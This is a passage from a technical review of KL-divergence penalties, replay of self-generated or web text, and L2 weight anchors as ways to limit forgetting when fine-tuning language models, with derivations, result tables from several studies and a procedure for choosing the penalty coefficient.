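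The gradients suggest why. As before, p is the tuned model's distribution and q is the reference model's. Let d be the distribution of next tokens in the substitute corpus. The average gradients on the logit of token v are

$$\text{next-token loss: } p_v-d_v \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } p_v-q_v$$

With a KL penalty, the corpus supplies only the contexts, and the reference model supplies the targets. Suppose the reference model is Llama, and it gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 in a context where the corpus continues with "tea" 70% of the time. At the first step, the model being trained still matches the reference model, so the KL gradient is zero. The next-token loss already has a gradient of −0.2 with respect to the logit for "tea", so it pushes the probability of "tea" up. The next-token loss therefore trains the model to imitate a new corpus before the model has forgotten anything.

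Training on substitute text with the next-token loss does not always do harm. Riemer and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, alongside the task, and this cut forgetting to about a third. They used LoRA and only 1,000 task examples, so the two results differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They measured their KL penalty on the task text. Measuring it on the web pages instead would have tested the argument above.

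In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank measured the KL penalty on general sentences from Wikipedia and books. These resemble BERT's pretraining data, but for newer models such as Llama 3.2 they are a substitute for it. Wilson and Frank used the reverse KL and searched for λ between 1 and 5,000. Their formula sums the KL over every token in 100 sentences, so if a sentence has 20 tokens, even λ = 1 corresponds to about 2,000 on a per-token average. Their experiments tested how models generalise grammar, not how well the penalty worked.

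### Why next-token loss on self-generated text is a KL penalty

When the replay text comes from the reference model itself, d equals q and the two gradients above agree on average. The same holds for whole texts. Let q(x) and p(x) be the probabilities that the reference and tuned models give to a text x. Averaged over texts sampled from the reference model, the next-token loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\ln p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\ln q(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)$$

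H(q), the entropy of the reference model's texts, does not depend on the tuned weights, so minimising the next-token loss on these texts also minimises the forward KL.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) is a sum over positions. Averaging each term over the next token that the reference model might have written gives the token-level KL at that position:

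$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

A training program can use either the exact token-level KL on the sampled texts or the next-token loss on the same texts. Their gradients have the same average, but the next-token version is noisier because it treats one sampled token as the whole target. Take the reference probabilities from the drinks example, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and suppose the tuned model still matches them exactly:

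| Sampled token | How often | Gradient on "tea" | Gradient on "coffee" | Gradient on "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 50% | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| coffee | 40% | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| water | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact KL gradient here is zero, but each sampled token still changes the logits. The sampled gradient has an average squared length of 1 − Σq², or 0.58. This noise is largest where the model is unsure of the next token and almost zero where it is nearly certain.

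λ multiplies this noise, and averaging over many tokens reduces it. For the same number of tokens, the squared noise is 1,600 times as large at λ = 10 as at λ = 0.25. Marek and colleagues attribute the difference between their KL and next-token results on self-generated text to this noise and to small batches. Shi and colleagues found little difference between the two losses at λ = 0.25.

The equivalence requires samples from the model's unmodified distribution. Many generation programs use top-p sampling, which at a setting of 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability and drops the rest. Next-token loss on these samples pushes the probabilities of the dropped tokens towards zero from the first step. The exact KL on the same texts does not, because it takes its targets from the reference model's full distribution.

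### Samples from an empty context

Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, built a method on this equivalence. They let the base model write from a start token alone, which they call context-free generation, and added the results to the fine-tuning data with a next-token loss on every token. They chose OLMo-1B because its pretraining data are public, which allowed a comparison with the real thing. The task data were about 400,000 mathematics problems with solutions. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, measured task fit, and the average of four benchmark scores measured retention:

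| Text added to the mathematics data | Retention score | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before tuning | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| Base model's answers to the same problems | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| Real pretraining text | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Context-free samples | 28.24 | 29.34 |

The base model's answers to the same problems were a poor choice because most of them were presumably wrong, so the model had to learn both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question. By the derivation above, training on these answers is roughly equivalent to a KL penalty on the task's own prompts.

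Surprisingly, context-free samples did better than real pretraining text. Nearly all of the difference in retention comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the samples scored 23.19 and the real text 10.69. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within a point of each other. The comparison also favours the samples a little, because Bansal and Sanghavi report the best of several amounts of generated text but only one amount of real text. With equal amounts, the samples were still clearly ahead, scoring 27.38 on retention and 26.00 on GSM8K.

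They suggest that noise in the pretraining text may be responsible. The next-token loss may also contribute, since on real text it continues pretraining instead of keeping the model's predictions unchanged. Marek and colleagues found that real and generated text worked about equally well with a KL penalty.

Retention needed only a small amount of generated text. With one sample for every ten mathematics problems, retention was 27.59 and GSM8K 28.43. Increasing this to two samples for every problem left retention about the same, at 27.81, but lowered GSM8K to 22.52. Bansal and Sanghavi kept the number of training steps fixed, so more replay meant fewer passes over the mathematics. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.2, which makes the text more random, made little difference.

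They also tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 32,000 medical examples. Plain SFT lowered its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.0% to 35.8%. Adding context-free samples raised it to 51.7%, although AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain over the base model is two problems. The average medical score also rose, from 48.1% with plain SFT to 52.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, plain SFT lowered the score by 5.6 points, and adding the samples recovered only one of them.

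When sampled from an empty context, this model often wrote "Wait", the word with which it starts to correct itself. It wrote "Wait" 4.9 times per medical answer before fine-tuning, 2.4 times after plain SFT, and 4.2 times after SFT with the KL penalty measured on these samples. So text sampled from an empty context can include some of the habits that a model acquired after pretraining.

Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text generated by the model, but couldn't make it varied enough to make a meaningful difference. They give no scores or sampling settings, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Repetitive samples would weaken a KL penalty, because it would be measured in only a few kinds of context.

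### What web-like text leaves out

A chat model is mostly used in contexts that rarely occur on web pages, so a KL penalty measured on random web text covers few examples of them. In these contexts, special markers separate the user's words from the model's. The model refuses some requests, may reason for thousands of tokens before it answers, and may call a search engine or run a program and then read the result.

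Shi and colleagues compared start-token samples with the base model's own answers to 9,600 general requests. The requests were split equally between instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation. These are the average results over the three models and two subjects, all with λ = 0.25:

| Replay text | Loss on it | IFEval change | HumanEval+ change | MMLU change | Average forgetting |
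|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | −44.9 | −30.5 | −0.4 | 28.1 |
| Task answers | KL | −43.3 | −21.4 | +0.1 | 20.6 |
| Start-token samples | KL | −14.2 | −15.9 | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Base model's answers | KL | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 2.4 |
| Base model's answers | next-token | −4.0 | −5.7 | −0.9 | 3.1 |
| Answers from a public dataset | next-token | −7.4 | −10.9 | −5.3 | 7.5 |

Average forgetting is the mean drop over five benchmarks, with any gain counted as zero. HumanEval+ tests programming. The models in every row learned a similar number of new facts, with gains of 14.0 to 15.7 points, so the better retention came with almost no loss in task fit.

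The MMLU column may explain why start-token samples looked nearly perfect in the Verilog experiment. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and scores barely changed even without a penalty. Marek and colleagues tested Llama only on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, which could easily have missed a 14-point loss in instruction following.

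Shi and colleagues may also have understated what start-token samples can do, because they tuned λ for the base model's answers and used the same value for every kind of text. Marek and colleagues, by contrast, tried values of 1, 3 and 10 on Llama. Shi and colleagues' comparison with task answers has a different weakness, since that penalty covered only about a tenth as many token positions. After allowing for chance in the choice of test questions, they found that the base model's answers were clearly better than start-token samples in four of the six settings, and that the KL and next-token versions were not clearly different in any.

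The last row used the same requests, but with answers from a public dataset. This caused more than twice as much forgetting as next-token training on the base model's answers. On SmolLM3, MMLU fell by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. Some of the dataset's answers contained stray formatting, but removing the most obvious example did not restore the MMLU score. Shi and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty on these answers, but it might have avoided much of the damage, as it did with the OLMo corpus.

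Their benchmarks resemble the requests in the replay text, so the 2.4-point figure measures abilities that the penalty covered directly. They did not test safety behaviour or long documents. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode and capped answers at 512 tokens, which cut off 34% to 41% of them. The penalty therefore never compared predictions deep inside a long chain of reasoning.

A KL penalty can sometimes protect a model's behaviour on text the penalty doesn't cover. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to explain its own behaviour, with a KL penalty on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The tuned model kept its ability to reason before answering, which plain SFT on answers without reasoning degrades. On held-out conversations, its predictions differed from the base model's by 0.03 nats, about the same difference as storing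 the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would make.

It is safer to include the behaviour that matters. For tool use, the replay text could be records of the base model using tools. For refusals, it could be harmful requests followed by the base model's refusals. A rare kind of text needs more than a token presence, because the penalty is an average. If texts of kind k make up a share $f_k$ of the replay batch, then

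$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{replay}}=\sum_k \lambda f_k\,\mathrm{KL}_k$$

Each of the five kinds of request in Shi and colleagues' work had an effective coefficient of 0.05. If refusals had made up 1% of the batch, their effective coefficient would have been 0.0025. Requests that closely resemble the new task are better left out of the penalty, because it would hold the model to the answers that training is supposed to change.

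The penalty can also be measured on fresh samples from the model being tuned, as in RLHF, so that it covers whatever the model starts to write during training. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) does this for a model that learns to output codes for items in a collection. The model being tuned continues ordinary prompts, and a forward KL compares the frozen model's full next-token distribution with the tuned model's at every position.

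### What each choice costs

These estimates again count a backward pass as two forward passes. Besides any pass through the reference model, replay text needs a forward and a backward pass through the tuned model. With sequences of equal length, the totals are:

| Penalty | Cost relative to plain SFT |
|---|---|
| KL on task text | 1.33 |
| KL on a replay batch a quarter the size of the task batch | 1.33 |
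| Next-token loss on a self-generated batch of that size | 1.25 |
| KL on a replay batch as large as the task batch | 2.33 |
| Next-token loss on a self-generated batch of that size | 2.00 |

Marek and colleagues used the quarter-size batch in most of their experiments, so their replay penalty needed no more computation than a penalty on task text. The next-token version saves memory as well, because the reference model can be unloaded once it has generated the replay text.

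Generating that text takes additional compute, since a model writes one token at a time. Shi and colleagues needed between 1.6 and 2.0 GPU-hours per model to produce 4.9 million tokens of start-token samples, roughly as long as one of their training runs. They generated the samples once for each model and used them for both subjects. Using real or substitute corpora avoids this additional compute, while using continuations from the model being tuned requires generating new text throughout training.

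## How does the strength coefficient trade task fit against retention?

Training a model on the same data with different values of λ, then plotting each run's task-fit score against its retention score, gives a trade-off curve. As λ increases, the curve runs from plain SFT (λ = 0), which usually learns and forgets a lot, to a model that has barely changed.

Plain SFT also has a trade-off curve, because lowering the learning rate or training for fewer steps reduces both learning and forgetting. If a penalised run forgets less than a plain run but also learns less, a plain run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have done just as well, so a fair comparison uses runs with equal task fit.

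Comparing methods at a single setting each can be misleading. Biderman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, using the learning rate at which each method learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced that result and then varied the learning rate. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and there was always a full fine-tuning run that beat LoRA on both measures. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing forgetting between models that perform equally well on the new task. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) sweeps each method's main settings and compares the whole curves of learning against forgetting.

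### The IBM sweep

Riemer and colleagues, at IBM, tuned four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They used five tasks: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a text answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each run used LoRA, 1,000 examples of one task, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The penalty was the reverse KL on the task text, and every result is an average over seven random seeds. Each cell gives forgetting first and task gain second, both in points:

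| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.3 / 2.3 | 5.1 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
| 3B | 14.4 / 2.1 | 6.7 / 2.6 | 0.1 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 0.4 |
| 7B | 17.1 / 2.6 | 9.7 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 2.2 | −0.2 / 1.1 |
| 14B | 20.9 / 2.9 | 11.9 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 1.7 | −0.3 / 1.0 |
| Average | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |

With λ = 0.001, all four models forgot less than with plain SFT and learned slightly more. A weak penalty can plausibly improve task fit because 1,000 examples are easy to overfit. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also found that their penalty raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on its training task, analog circuits, by 2.71 points over plain SFT. The IBM improvement in task gain is only 0.2 points, though, and the results tables give no standard errors.

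Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces forgetting by 7.2 points and task gain by 0.9 points, a ratio of 8 to 1. Almost no forgetting remains at 0.01, so raising λ again to 0.1 reduces forgetting by only 1.2 more points, while task gain falls by another 1.1.

Riemer and colleagues repeated the sweep with replay, adding one passage of web text, trained with the next-token loss, for every task example:

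| λ | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 |

At equal task fit, replay alone and the KL penalty alone cause similar forgetting. Replay caused 5.4 points of forgetting at a task gain of 2.4, and linear interpolation between the KL results at λ = 0.001 and 0.01 gives about 6.0 points at the same gain. The KL penalty at λ = 0.001 caused more forgetting (8.4 points), but its task gain was also slightly higher. Combining the two methods is clearly better than using either alone, with 2.8 points of forgetting at a gain of 2.6, compared with an interpolated 7.6 for the KL penalty alone. Using three passages per example instead of one reduced forgetting at λ = 0.001 to 2.0 points, and using seven did no better.

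Riemer and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. With plain SFT, the 1.5B model lost 19% of its starting score and the 14B model lost 31%. After training, the 14B model scored 47.4 on general benchmarks, below the 1.5B model's score of 48.1 before training. But they used the same learning rate for every size, chosen on the 3B model, and it may have been too high for the largest ones. When Chavan and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3 models on science problems, average losses rose from 18.6 points at 1.7B to 27.1 at 4B, then fell to 25.5 at 8B, 17.2 at 14B and 15.6 at 32B. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

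### What the IBM scores measure

The task gain is a change in BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn the words of the generated and reference answers into vectors and measures how closely they match. Riemer and colleagues used it to put five different tasks on one scale. But the models already scored about 81 before training, and no setting raised the average by more than 2.7 points, so the trade-off covers a narrow range. BERTScore is also higher when an answer resembles the reference in length and style. Because a KL penalty keeps the model close to its old style, some of the lost task gain may reflect style rather than ability.

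Retention is the average of six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). In Shi and colleagues' experiments, plain SFT lowered IFEval by 44.9 points but MMLU by only 0.4. The IBM models' average loss of 15.4 points may also have been uneven. For example, they could have lost about 46 points each on HumanEval and IFEval and none on the other four.

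### Coefficients from different papers

Published coefficients span more than six orders of magnitude, and the penalties behind them differ in several ways:

| Source | λ | KL direction | Text | Averaging and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | 0.001–0.1 | reverse | task | formula leaves token averaging open |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.05 | forward | task | task loss weighted by token probability |
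| Du and colleagues | 0.02, 0.1 | k3 estimate | task | demonstrated tokens only; same weighting |
| Li and colleagues | 0.1, 1.86 | forward | task | mean over answer tokens |
| Chen, Zhuang and colleagues | 0.1 | reverse | task | computed at each token position |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* | 0.2 | reverse | task | mean over examples |
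| Marek and colleagues | 1–10 | forward | replay | separate replay batch |
| Wilson and Frank | 1–5,000 | reverse | replay | sum over all tokens in 100 sentences |

The choice of text explains much of the range, since a coefficient of 10 is extreme on task text but workable on replay text.

In the IBM results, λ = 0.1 removed almost three quarters of the models' task gain. A reverse KL averaged over tokens should be weak at that coefficient, because the optimal probability for a demonstrated token with a base probability of 0.01 is 0.996. The program may have summed the KL over each answer but averaged the SFT loss. For a 50-token answer, λ = 0.1 would then correspond to 5 per token, and the optimal probability would be about 0.09. This is only a guess, but it would also fit the results of Chavan and colleagues, who tried the same three coefficients with full fine-tuning and found none that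 preserved general abilities.

Zhu and colleagues weight each token's task loss by the token's probability, which also changes the balance. For a token with a probability of 0.1, this makes the task gradient ten times smaller, so λ = 0.05 acts like λ = 0.5 in the ordinary loss.

The direction of the KL also matters, since forward KL is stricter at some coefficients and reverse KL at others. Zhu and colleagues compared both directions at several values of λ and found consistent improvements on medical and general-knowledge questions only with forward KL. The comparison is more convincing because it covers several values of λ instead of one.

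### Learning rate and training length

Marek and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning rate using models with 6 million weights. They pretrained each model to the same loss on English text, then fine-tuned it at various learning rates until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting, with or without a KL penalty. A higher learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting. But below a certain fine-tuning rate, halving the rate again doubled the number of steps without improving retention.

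When Marek and colleagues mixed English replay text into each batch, models trained at high learning rates reached the Spanish target quickly without the forgetting that such rates otherwise cause. Plain SFT at a low learning rate can therefore compete strongly on retention, but it takes far longer to train.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the effect by proving that the forgetting in one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss. To keep the same limit, a batch with a loss of 4 needs half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay bounded, and actual forgetting may be far below the limit.

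Wang and colleagues show how much a lower learning rate can achieve by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 93.0%, while the average on general benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 49.6%. At 10⁻⁵, general performance fell by more than 53%. They also tested a KL penalty, but only at λ = 0.2, so there is only one point on its trade-off curve for each model and task.

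When λ and the learning rate change together, it is hard to tell which one mattered. During development, Du and colleagues paired their weaker anchor with higher learning rates, and they chose the stronger anchor with the lower rate. That combination may well be sensible, but it doesn't show that the model needed the stronger anchor.

A difference in training steps can cause the same confusion. In one comparison by Li and colleagues on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, plain SFT ran for 156 steps and solved 31 of 89 software problems. The run with a KL penalty solved only 16, but it trained for only 32 steps, so the penalty may not be the cause of the lower score.

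Task scores also level off before retention does. Wang and colleagues varied the length of training for their method, which repeatedly moves its target a little closer to a finished SFT model. The score on medical calculations soon stopped improving, while general performance kept changing in no steady direction. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the new data. This rule is consistent, but an earlier checkpoint may fit the task almost as well and have forgotten less.

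### Temperature and batch size

Some programs soften both models' predictions before comparing them, as Li and Hoiem did with image classifiers. They divide every logit by a temperature T, which changes the forward KL's gradient on the logit of token v to

$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\left(p_v^{(T)}-q_v^{(T)}\right)$$

where $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the softened predictions of the tuned and reference models. In the tea merchant example with λ = 1, raising T from 1 to 2 changes the gradients as follows:

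| Token | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2, with the KL multiplied by T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.553 |
| coffee | −0.310 | −0.080 | −0.319 |
| water | −0.090 | −0.058 | −0.234 |

Without a correction, the higher temperature weakens the penalty, much as a lower λ would. A common correction is to multiply the KL by T², which here makes the penalty stronger than at T = 1. With or without the correction, the unlikely token "water" gets a larger share of the total push, so no change in λ exactly reproduces a change in temperature.

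Temperature can also change which direction of KL works better. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), which trained small models to imitate larger ones, reverse KL did better at T = 1, but forward KL did better at higher temperatures. For GPT-2 Base, forward KL's average score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 19.41 to 20.97 at T = 3. Those experiments measured how well the small models learned but did not measure retention. *RAFT* (2026) varied the temperature between 1 and 2 in fine-tuning for specialist domains and measured both domain accuracy and general ability, as a test of an anchor should.

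The number of texts in each KL batch can affect retention even when λ stays the same. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that, in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B, increasing the batch from 8 to 16 texts substantially improved retention in mathematics, while increasing it to 32 added little. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the penalty, so poor retention doesn't always mean that λ is too low.

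### Spare capacity

A model may not have room for both its old abilities and the new ones. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would limit a model with 6 million weights to about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text the models had generated.

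The model with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but for the heavily pretrained model, changing λ only traded performance in one language for performance in the other.

In a larger sweep, Marek and colleagues trained each model until it reached a target Spanish loss or completed 100 epochs. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models never reached the target. Among models with the same initial pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

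The penalty itself doesn't seem to cause this limit. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mixed English and Spanish from the start, it couldn't reach a low loss on both languages either.

It is less clear how often this limit matters in practice. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, but developers train some released models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the smallest of those could be close to their limit. If every useful value of λ hurts the task, even with a long run and a low learning rate, a developer could try the same sweep on a larger model.

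### Choosing λ

A reasonable procedure for a KL penalty is:

1. Run plain SFT at three or more learning rates and save several checkpoints from each run. These give the curve that the penalty has to beat.
2. Sweep λ in factors of ten, for example from 0.001 to 1 on task text or from 0.1 to 10 on replay text. Then try values between the most promising ones.
3. At each checkpoint, measure drift on held-out task text and on general text, as well as task fit and retention.
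4. Before looking at the results, decide how much retention you are willing to lose, both on average and on any ability that matters especially.
5. Pick the run with the best task fit within that budget. Repeat it with new random seeds, and test it on benchmarks that played no part in the choice.

The finer grid in step 2 matters because the trade-off can change a lot between two values on a coarse grid. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) used a KL penalty to limit an unwanted trait that a model was picking up from its training data. Task accuracy fell by 0.7 points at λ = 0.5, 3.5 at λ = 1, 8.8 at λ = 2 and 12.3 at λ = 5. A sweep of only 0.5 and 5 would have missed the compromises at 1 and 2.

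Measuring drift separately on task text and general text helps diagnose a bad result. Some drift on task text is necessary because the model has to change its answers there. Large drift on general text suggests that the penalty is too weak or covers the wrong text. If there is little drift on either and the task score is poor, λ is probably too high or the run too short. Li and colleagues measured drift on held-out task text, while Chavan and colleagues used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that drift on the new task reliably predicted forgetting, but a penalty can reduce that drift without preserving the abilities it was meant to protect.

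Li and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.5-4B also show why task loss is not enough:

| λ | Weight on the demonstrated token | Held-out task loss | Drift on task text | Problems solved (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.376 | 0.073 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.377 | 0.043 | 57 |
| 1.86 | 0.35 | 0.401 | 0.006 | 50 |

At λ = 0.1, drift fell by 41% with almost no change in task loss. At λ = 1.86, the loss rose by only 0.025 nats, but the model solved nine fewer problems than with plain SFT and four fewer than the base model. These differences could be partly due to chance, since there were only 89 problems.

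The IBM results can be used to choose λ for a given limit on retention loss. Suppose the limit is an average loss of 2 points. With the KL penalty alone, the best λ in the grid is 0.01, with a task gain of 1.8. With three passages of replay text per task example, λ = 0.001 also meets the limit and raises the gain to 2.7, but training takes about four times the compute of plain SFT. That average includes a 3.8-point loss on the 14B model, which would need a stronger penalty to meet the limit on its own.

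### Setting a target KL

Another approach is to choose how much drift to allow and let the program find λ:

$$\text{minimise } L_{\text{SFT}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL} \le \kappa$$

Here κ is the allowed drift, in nats per token. The program raises λ when the measured KL is above κ and lowers it when the KL is below. One simple rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,\exp\!\left[0.1\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\kappa}-1\right)\right]$$

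If the KL stays at twice the target, λ grows by about 10.5% per update and doubles after seven updates. The KL used in the update should be a running average over several batches, because an estimate from a single batch can be noisy.

The two models are identical at the start of training, so the KL is zero and this rule keeps lowering λ just before the model begins to drift. A minimum value for λ, or a delay before the first adjustment, prevents this. Large adjustments can also make λ swing back and forth, because the model takes time to respond to each change.

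A target KL removes some of the differences between papers, since rescaling the task loss no longer changes the intended drift. But the target, κ, still needs tuning. Plain SFT on software-agent recordings produced a drift of 0.073 nats in Li and colleagues' Qwen3.5-4B and 0.245 nats in their Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which trained on five times as many recordings. A target of 0.07 nats would hardly affect the first model but severely restrict the second.

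*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning for safety, chose its coefficient by looking for resulting KL values that preserved the model's helpfulness score and kept the variety of its outputs roughly constant. Below a certain threshold, allowing more KL gave better safety scores after later fine-tuning, so the smallest drift isn't always the best choice, even when the aim is to make behaviour last.

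### Tuning an L2 anchor

An L2 anchor needs a wider search, because its coefficient depends on the size of the model and on how the program applies the penalty. A short plain SFT run can provide a starting value. Suppose the run lowers the task loss by ΔL and moves the weights a squared distance D². If the loss is roughly quadratic along that path and the run ends near its minimum, the curvature along the path is

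$$h \approx \frac{2\,\Delta L}{D^2}$$

Setting λ = h should then let the weights move about half as far in that direction and give up about a quarter of the reduction in task loss. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights, D² was 80, so if the loss fell by 0.4, the starting value for λ is 0.01. The loss is not really quadratic, so it makes sense to search at least a factor of 100 above and below this value.

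That estimate applies when the penalty is part of the loss. If the program instead pulls the weights back in a separate step under AdamW, λ needs to be about 100 to have a substantial effect over 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Doubling the learning rate doubles this pull, so a learning-rate sweep should report both λ and the learning rate times λ.

The program should log how far the model moves from the base, to check that the anchor is working. The coefficient should still be chosen using drift and benchmark scores, because models equally far from the base can behave differently. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compares its method with an L2 anchor and with weight averaging, which takes a weighted average of the base and fine-tuned weights. Averaging is a useful baseline because varying the mixture gives a trade-off curve from one finished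 run. If an L2 anchor doesn't retain more than averaging at equal task fit, it isn't worth a separate sweep.

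## Does holding the outputs retain more than holding the weights?

Holding the outputs probably retains more than holding the weights, but few experiments have compared the two penalties directly, and the clearest of them tuned the KL penalty more carefully than the L2 anchor. More evidence exists on the related question of whether forgetting tracks the change in a model's predictions or the change in its weights.

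### Predicting forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model had forgotten, regardless of how it was trained. Repeating language-model training hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so they ran the main comparison on a small image classifier. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

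The digit task tested only whether the model could tell even digits from odd ones. The model answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Many different sets of predictions could therefore score 100%, just as many different texts can correctly answer the same question.

They used five training methods and a wide range of learning rates, which gave about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. For each candidate measurement they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

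| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between predictions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute differences) | 0.34 |
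| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 0.55 |

KL did far better than any measure of weight change. The table leaves out the plain L2 distance between weights, which is what an L2 anchor penalises. The nearest entry is the Fisher-weighted version, which should have been helped by Shenfeld and colleagues computing the Fisher values on inputs from the old task. But the L2 distance between predictions did no better than the weight measures, so the choice of distance matters as well as whether it is measured on outputs or weights.

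A higher learning rate tends to increase both drift and forgetting, which probably inflates all of these fits, including those for weight distance. This inflation therefore doesn't explain why KL had the better fit.

Forward KL predicted forgetting less closely in language models than in the image classifier. When Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the R² was 0.71. The paper attributes the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The ranking of KL against weight distance comes from the image classifier.

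A quantity can predict an outcome without causing it, so they also ran a test in which they chose the training labels to keep KL low. For each digit image, they found the label distribution closest to the base model's predictions that made every answer correct. This distribution keeps the base model's proportions among the correct labels and sets the others to zero. For example, if the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02 for an image of an even digit, the closest correct distribution gives each even label 0.2. Its KL from the base model is ln(0.2/0.18), or 0.105 nats. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every even image "0". A model that learns this perfectly is equally accurate, but its KL from the base model in this example is ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats.

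SFT on labels drawn from the closest distribution gave the best trade-off in the experiment, better than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. Both results suggest that what the model is trained to predict matters more than the training algorithm.

This supports choosing training answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It is weaker support for adding a KL penalty to SFT, because none of the five methods did that. A penalty leaves the labels unchanged, so training still moves the model towards them.

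### Fresh answers and the KL term

Chen and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning retains more because it uses on-policy data (answers sampled from the current model), not because of its KL term. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

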